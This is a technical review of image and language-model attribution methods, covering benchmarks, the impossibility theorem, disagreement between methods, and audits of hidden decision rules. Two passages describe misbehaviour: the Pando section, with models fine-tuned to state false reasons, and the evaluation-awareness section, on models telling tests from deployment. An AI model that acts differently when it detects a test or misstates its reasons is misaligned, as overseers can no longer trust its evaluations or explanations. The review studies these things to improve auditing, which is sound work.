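Most evidence about attribution for images comes from convolutional networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark to test whether this evidence also holds for transformers. They ran 13 methods on 1,000 photographs and eight models: a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six newer designs. They ran AttnLRP and *attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights of all layers, only on ViT-B/16.

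Their main comparison used the *pointing game*, which counts a success if the highest-scored pixel falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object. They ranked the methods on each model and correlated the rankings between models. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and one near 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a model with a linear form of attention that needs less compute, it was only 0.17. A method's good result on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a transformer.

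#### How the rectangle flattered Grad-CAM

The rectangles covered 59 per cent of the image on average, so even a random pixel succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. The test also uses only the map's peak. Grad-CAM produces a broad blob, and because the rectangles were usually central, a blob near the centre almost always has its peak inside the rectangle.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the total attribution fell inside the object's exact outline. The table compares Grad-CAM and VarGrad on both tests.

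| Model | Grad-CAM: peak in rectangle | Grad-CAM: share on object | VarGrad: peak in rectangle | VarGrad: share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
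| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random map | about 0.60 | 0.18 | about 0.60 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest score was inside the rectangle for every photograph, yet 49 per cent of its attribution was off the object. No method put more than 60 per cent on the object, but this test covered only six gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods, and did not include Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP or the removal-based methods.

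VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models, but this may be partly because it computes a variance, so its scores grow with the square of the gradient. If a map has a score of 3 on the object and 1 off it, 75 per cent of the total is on the object. Squaring the scores raises this to 90 per cent without changing their order.

The correlation of 0.35 comes from the rectangle test, which also needs some caution because eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on ResNet-50, so tiny differences decided their ranks. But the stricter test also shows a clear reversal, with Grad-CAM joint first of the six methods on ResNet-50 and last on EfficientViT-B2.

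Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on the EfficientViT models to linear attention, which spreads information across the image and flattens the final features. Because the models they tested range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, they cannot fully separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of its size.

#### Falling on the object is not faithfulness

A map that outlines the object perfectly may still be unfaithful, because networks also use the background. Both tests therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Passemiers and colleagues mention a classifier that may recognise horses by the wooden hurdles near them. If it does, a correct map would highlight the hurdles and do badly on both tests. An edge detector that traced the horse would do better, although its output contains no information about the network.

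The benchmark included two measures of faithfulness, but neither reliably distinguished the methods. The first altered random sets of 224 pixels and correlated the sum of their scores with the change in output. Average correlations for all methods and models lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. The methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Because 224 pixels make up less than half a per cent of the image, altering them may barely affect the output. The second measure gave Grad-CAM 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, and differences between methods were not significant after correction.

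Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a fast default for vision transformers without linear attention. It took about 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 480 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients and 11 seconds for covering parts of the image in turn. They based the recommendation on how well the methods locate objects, so it is more relevant to users who want to find the object than to those who want to know what the network used.

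### Stability under small input changes

If two inputs look the same and produce the same output, users may expect similar maps. Nishankar and colleagues tested this with *max-sensitivity*, which records the largest change in the map over several slightly altered copies of an image. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scored 0.24 and the plain gradient scored 0.77, with lower scores meaning more stable maps. The test used only three copies per image, so it probably missed the largest changes. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which deliberately chosen alterations produced arbitrary maps but hardly changed the prediction.

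The most extreme failures depended on the model. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. It divides by a combination of second and third derivatives, and this combination can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. In a rerun on 100 images, its median score on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one image reached 523 and pulled the average up to 18.1, so the median is the better summary.

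Scores also depend on the software. Ordinary Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main experiment but 0.27 in the rerun, which used a different implementation and a different choice of layer.

Stability is worth little on its own. Attention rollout was very stable, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat, and a map that never changed would get a perfect score. Some changes are also correct, because when the other input of min(x₁, x₂) becomes the smaller one, the feature that limits the output changes, and a faithful gradient has to change with it.

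### The impossibility theorem

Better testing cannot remove every problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some questions about a model cannot be answered reliably from certain kinds of scores, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would improve the prediction or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the prediction.

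The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

The baseline must also lie partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Integrated Gradients satisfies the first two conditions, and so does *SHAP*, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values. The plain gradient does not, because it is not complete.

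#### The proof with one feature

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which must be f(x) − f(x′), so the slope at the input or the baseline doesn't affect it. The table shows four models with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Each model follows the given formula between 0.8 and 1.2, and a straight line connects its output at 0 to its output at 0.8.

| Model | Formula near x = 1 | Output at 0 | Complete score | Gradient at x = 1 |
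|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 − x | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | x | 5 | −4 | 1 |

Raising x increases A's output, lowers B's and doesn't change C's, yet all three have a score of 1. Models A and D are identical near the input, but their scores are 1 and −4. The general proof changes the model in the same way, outside the neighbourhood of the input, to produce any desired score. For several features, it uses a sum of single-feature functions, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case in the table.

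#### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose a user predicts that raising a feature will raise the model's output whenever the feature's score is positive. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate such a rule by its lowest success rate across all possible models whose output rises and its lowest across all those whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent for both, while always predicting a rise gives 100 and 0. They prove that for any rule based on the scores, the two rates add up to at most 100 per cent.

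The theorem is about guarantees. It limits what users can infer from the scores, but it does not mean that the scores are wrong half the time for the networks people actually train. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the requirements that the theorem places on the method.

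Bilodeau and colleagues also tested for the problem in practice, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets and then varying single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. In almost all the tests, Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting the direction of a feature's effect and at identifying influential features. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method was close to chance on images, but the features were single pixels, whose effects are probably too small to matter to most users.

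One of these mistakes appears in a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' measured survival, but values near zero do not support that conclusion.

#### What remains possible

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the effect of a change. The gradient also still measures sensitivity, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can detect sensitivity reliably for small enough changes. Complete scores still add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, which is a rise of 1 in models A, B and C.

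Users can test a larger change by making it and running the model. One run shows whether an extra 1,000 pounds of income would help an applicant. Searching a whole neighbourhood of inputs takes more runs. For ten watermark pixels and a model whose slope has a known limit, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1 per cent in the output at least 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

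Another proof, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that stability can conflict with usefulness. Scores that vary continuously can indicate the wrong change near a decision boundary, where the best direction of change switches. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can. For instance, in the earlier case where either of two features is enough, one score for the pair correctly predicts the effect of removing both.

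### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give conflicting answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent had met this problem in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same study found a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks.

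Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For model B, the gradient is −1 and the complete score is 1. Both are right, since the output rose on the way from the baseline to the input but is falling at the input. Methods can also differ in their target output, their baseline, or what they substitute for missing features. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to such choices and argue that the question of which method is correct is usually a question of which assumptions one prefers.

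If two attribution calculations use the same target, baseline and definition of a contribution, they should agree. If they don't, as can happen when Integrated Gradients is run with 20 steps and then with 300, at least one is inaccurate. Methods that define a contribution differently can still be wrong about a shared question, such as whether a region can affect the output at all.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This might make the models easier to explain, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can share the same error.

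### An order for the checks

The following order starts with checks that may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. State the question as a change to the input. If only a few changes matter, make them and run the model instead of relying on scores.
2. Compare the scores with those from a copy of the model with random weights, both with and without their signs. Include inputs with several objects or several pieces of evidence, since a correct map of a single object may not change.
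3. Recompute the scores for slightly altered inputs that leave the output almost unchanged. Report the median change and the worst one.
4. Run removal tests with random features for comparison and at least two kinds of replacement.
5. If the decision justifies the expense, train a model of the same design on data with a planted clue. Confirm that its accuracy depends on the clue before checking whether the scores find it.
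6. Compare the scores with a second method that uses the same target output and baseline and measures the same quantity. If they differ, find the error before using either.

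## What the scores are used for in studying models

Attribution scores can be faithful to a model and still not help an auditor predict its decisions or catch its mistakes. They help only if they add information that the model's outputs don't already show.

### Predicting a model's decisions

The simplest way to find out how a language model makes a decision is to ask it. If it answers truthfully, a tool that examines its internals may seem useful but reveal nothing more. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the "elicitation confounder" and built a benchmark to control for it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no, each using its own hidden rule. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of ten fields. In the car-buying scenario, the fields include brand, colour, fuel economy and price, and a one-field rule might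 be to buy any car that does 32 miles per gallon or less. The other two scenarios are choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

A third of the models learned to follow each answer with the true reason. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields that the rule doesn't use, and the rest learned only the answers. For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's decisions, usually with one tool's output for those inputs. GPT-5.1 then wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs.

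The plain-gradient tool scored each field by taking the gradient of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit and summing its size over the field's tokens. Relevance patching did the same with modified derivatives. The *logit lens* converts a model's intermediate activations directly into predicted tokens. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as a large set of internal features, only a few of which are active at once, and *circuit tracing* maps how features of this kind influence one another. The table shows the percentage of decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

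| Information added to the ten examples | Models that give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
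| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search without a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models gave no reasons or false ones, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and relevance patching did best. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. When the models gave true reasons, no tool did better than asking the models directly.

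The gradient results are less impressive when compared with the last row of the table, a program that samples 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it did about as well as the plain gradient, and on models with false reasons it nearly matched relevance patching. The program has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a tree, which GPT-5.1 was not told. Still, better use of the ten examples would have achieved much of what the gradient scores did.

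#### The right fields without the thresholds

The scores helped much more with finding the fields than with predicting the decisions. For models that gave no reasons, when GPT-5.1 had relevance patching, 90 per cent of the fields in its rules were correct, and the rules included 74 per cent of the true fields. With the examples alone, the figures were 69 and 59 per cent, and with sparse autoencoder features they were 70 and 62 per cent.

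Zhong and colleagues combine the two percentages into a single score, F1. For rules with four fields, relevance patching raised F1 by 22.7 points but prediction accuracy by only 3.6. A complete tree with four fields has 15 splits. A score for "price" does not include the price at which the decision changes.

GPT-5.1 also failed to use some of the information it had. One rule depended on drivetrain, horsepower and colour, which had the three highest average scores (14.2, 12.4 and 7.7). But GPT-5.1 wrote a rule with only drivetrain and colour, which predicted 75 per cent of the decisions.

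#### What the scores respond to

To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues scored each field in 80 of the car models and analysed what made the scores vary. The table shows the percentage of the variation each factor explains, for the five fields with only two possible values.

| Method | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
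| Plain gradient | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The logit lens gave some fields higher scores than others regardless of the rule. The gradient methods' scores depended mainly on whether the rule used the field. The sparse autoencoder's result is harder to interpret because its field scores counted only internal features whose automatic descriptions mentioned the field. The descriptions rarely mentioned it, so the problem may lie in the descriptions rather than the features.

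The number fields, which this analysis leaves out, show a weakness of the plain gradient. It gave price an average score of 45.6 in models that ignored price, higher than the 25.8 it gave colour in models that used colour. This is probably because a price takes up more tokens, and adding up norms favours long features. With relevance patching, the same averages were 7.3 and 10.0, and every field's average when the rule used it was higher than any field's average when the rule ignored it. This may partly explain why relevance patching did better, since an auditor with a single model has to compare different fields.

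#### Whether the full map made the difference

The gradient tools scored all ten fields, whereas the sparse autoencoder tool listed only the top internal features, about 20 for each of the model's 26 layers. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether full coverage caused the difference in results. The tools also differed in what they measured and in the length of their output, and the prompt given to GPT-5.1 for the gradient tools said that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule.

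The indirect evidence is mostly against the idea. A version of the logit lens that reported a value for field names at every layer did no better than the ordinary version. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the method. The best of its 78 versions showed only the four highest-scoring fields for each example, although it still listed the averages for all ten. It predicted 82.7 per cent of decisions in the car scenario, against 80.7 per cent for relevance patching. The agent had changed several other things, so the shorter list may not have caused the improvement, but it evidently did little harm. A direct test would give GPT-5.1 the gradient scores for all ten fields in one run and only the top three of those scores in another.

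In these models, a high score for a field is good evidence that the rule uses it. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which rules out guarantees for certain kinds of scores but not success on particular models. But confirming that a field matters requires an intervention. To establish the correct answers, Zhong and colleagues changed each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the decision changed more than 1 per cent of the time.

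Anyone who can compute gradients can usually run this check too, so the scores are most valuable when few runs are possible or there are too many candidates to test. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than using the examples alone, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew. Ordinary text has no labelled fields, so in a real audit the auditor would also have to identify the candidates.

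### Finding the words that make a text look like a test

Some language models can tell when a prompt comes from an evaluation, which is a problem if they then behave differently. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used Integrated Gradients to look for the words responsible. They asked Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium to label 300 texts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", used the difference between the two labels' logits as the target output, and averaged each token's scores over all the texts. They call tokens with positive averages promoters and those with negative averages inhibitors. The promoters included the markers of multiple-choice questions.

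In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total attribution, compared with about 45 per cent in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the small model matches surface patterns while the larger one uses the context as a whole. The two models' written reasoning also supports this conclusion, but the attribution result is weak evidence for it, because a model that relied on fifty scattered formatting marks would also have widely spread scores.

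The researchers then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts, replacing promoters with inhibitors of similar meaning. In a separate test, they shifted the models' activations away from a direction associated with evaluation. The table shows how often the label changed from "Evaluation" to "Deployment".

| Model | Rewritten prompt | Shifted activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
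| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |
| Average of six models | 48.2% | 27.0% | 70.6% |

These results are better evidence that wording affects the label than the scores are. They do not confirm the role of any particular word, because the rewriting changed many words at once and the experiment did not test rewriting without the word list. Rewriting an exam question as a casual request may also make "Deployment" the right answer. A cleaner test would compare replacing one promoter at a time with replacing a random word. To find out whether the words also change how the model behaves, researchers would have to measure its behavior as well as the label it gives when asked.

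### Comparing models by their attribution patterns

Public collections contain hundreds of thousands of language models, many of them poorly documented modifications of others. In *ABLE*, Wang and colleagues used attribution patterns to fingerprint 239 of them. They gave every model the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions and computed gradient times input for each word of the question, with the log-probability of each answer option as the target output. A random projection then compressed each model's scores into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between models.

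The fingerprints of related models tended to be close together. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a pair of models had a documented relationship. It was right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best alternative and 67 per cent for always answering "no". The lead is uncertain because each test used only about 27 of the 135 pairs, so five percentage points correspond to between one and two pairs. The alternative was marginally ahead (0.911 against 0.906) on a measure that does not depend on the classifier's cut-off.

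The fingerprints also predicted how models would rank on five standard benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89. Each prediction used all the other models, including any close relatives, so some of this success may come from recognising a model's family.

The scores can be less accurate for this use than for explaining a prediction. Gradient times input can misstate a word's contribution, but if it does so in the same way for related models, the error is part of the fingerprint. A good fingerprint is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are faithful. Wang and colleagues warn that similar training data or objectives can produce similar patterns even when neither model derives from the other, and they recommend treating a match as a reason to investigate. Training records or a comparison of the weights are needed to establish that one model derives from another, and a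 removal test on both models would be needed to show that they depend on the same words.

### Spreading a reward over tokens

Attribution scores can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model typically gets one reward for a correct final answer, and every token of its solution gets equal credit. A *process reward model*, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning, gives more detailed feedback, but a step can still contain hundreds of tokens. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide each step's reward among its tokens according to how much each token affected it.

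Their score estimates how far the reward would fall if a neutral "null" token replaced token i:

Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀)

where ∇R is the gradient of the step's reward R with respect to the token's embedding eᵢ, and e₀ is the embedding of the null token. This is gradient times input with a baseline other than zero, and it takes one backward pass for all the tokens. The token's reward is then

R + η × R × |Iᵢ| / Σ|Iⱼ|

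with η = 0.5. If a step has a reward of 0.8 and its three tokens score 3, −1 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.04, 0.88 and 0.88. The second token gets as much as the third, although its score suggests that it lowered the reward.

The table shows the effect on a mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as average accuracy on seven sets of problems.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
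|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Plus the step's reward, equal for all its tokens | 50.6% |
| Plus token shares, with the padding token as null token | 53.8% |
| The same, with the signs of the scores kept | 52.6% |
| The same as the 53.8% version, with a vector of zeros as null token | 51.4% |
| The same as the 53.8% version, with the end-of-turn token as null token | 50.3% |

More than half of the 5.8-point gain came from dividing the reward within steps. None of the reported ablations shuffles the shares at random, which would show whether it matters that the right tokens get the larger rewards. Comparing null tokens provides some indirect evidence that it does. All three null tokens distribute the reward unevenly, but the end-of-turn token did no better than giving every token the same reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token is a poor baseline because the reward model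 associates it with a finished answer.

Better accuracy after training justifies using the scores as a training signal, but it does not show that a highly scored token was the mistake in a wrong step. The scores explain the reward model, which can be wrong, and final accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent with the weakest of three reward models. A researcher can check a token's score by making the replacement and running the reward model again. Checking whether the token was the error requires correcting it, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether the answer improves.

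### Scoring internal features

Attribution methods can also score features other than words or pixels. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored the features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a film review is positive. They then applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the probe, and compared the scores with the effects of intervening in GPT-2 itself. For each of 116 features, they increased the activation and measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

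With a nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects (correlations of −0.16 to −0.03, not statistically significant). Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that matter to the model.

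Despite this result, the methods may have explained the probe well. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2 does not use when it predicts the next word, and a correct explanation of the probe would then give that feature a high score. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the language model. It is safer to take the gradient of the language model's own output, as attribution patching does, so that the scores and the interventions concern the same quantity.

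In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had caused the change in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the methods distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only emotional word, the methods did little better than chance (0.51 to 0.52). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A low score in the edited sentence is therefore not evidence that a feature was unaffected, and a researcher who wants to know what a missing word would have contributed has to put it back.

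Although all of this comes from one layer of one small model, it is a good reason to treat a ranked list of internal features as candidates, and to switch each one off or amplify it before describing what it does.

### Whether maps help people find errors

Developers often show a heatmap next to a prediction, hoping people will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the input. This works only if maps of wrong predictions look different from maps of correct ones and people notice the difference.

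In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the first condition. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then applied them to X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. About half to two thirds of the diseases the networks reported were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly the Grad-CAM map for each report was concentrated on the chest, and checked whether this distinguished correct reports from false alarms.

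At the original hospital, the maps scored close to chance, with 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. In Hanoi, the maps became informative for the convolutional network, scoring 0.62, but confidence still scored higher, at 0.69. Adding the maps to a detector that already used confidence never improved its score by more than about 0.01.

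Adding the maps made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi. At the original hospital, the detector had learned that maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi, such maps were associated with fewer errors.

No radiologist looked at the maps in this study. One might notice that a map highlights the wrong lung, which a measure of how concentrated the map is on the chest would miss. Chapagai and colleagues also point out a more basic limit. Some networks average their last layer over the whole image before classifying it. In those networks, the closely related class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the class score, so it cannot serve as independent evidence about the decision.

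Experiments with people give little reason to expect the second condition to hold. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews older image studies in which measures of faithfulness had no clear relationship to how well people could predict a model's output. Some studies found that explanations made people rely on an AI more whether or not it was right, while others found that they reduced overreliance. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

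To keep people from relying on prior knowledge, Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants curves with many peaks and valleys. A simulated AI classified each curve by a single peak or valley, and a heatmap highlighted the position of that peak or valley with varying accuracy. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 new curves, with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly.

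| Overlap between the heatmap and the true position | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100 and 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive, but at 70 per cent most of the benefit was gone. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants did little better than guessing. The experiment tested whether people can learn a model's rule from heatmaps, which is probably necessary for spotting when the model departs from that rule. It did not test whether people can find errors, because the simulated AI never made a mistake.

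Other studies ask participants for their opinions instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Such ratings do not always reflect understanding. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

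A map can also lead people to reject a correct prediction. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that the model correctly classified as malignant. Seven of eight radiologists thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original, incorrect diagnosis of a benign tumour. This is one case, selected because it went wrong, and the radiologists might have kept their diagnosis without a map. The opposite mistake is also possible, because *Feature salience* (2026) cautions that a map may highlight a brain lesion only because it stands out visually, whether or not it was informative to the model.

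An odd-looking attribution map is a reason to examine the case more closely, but not to overrule the model. If a map highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the developer can cover the label, or copy it onto other X-rays, and see whether the predictions change. To find out whether maps help the people who use them, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to work with or without maps on cases that include real model errors. They would then count the errors the readers catch and the correct predictions they reject.
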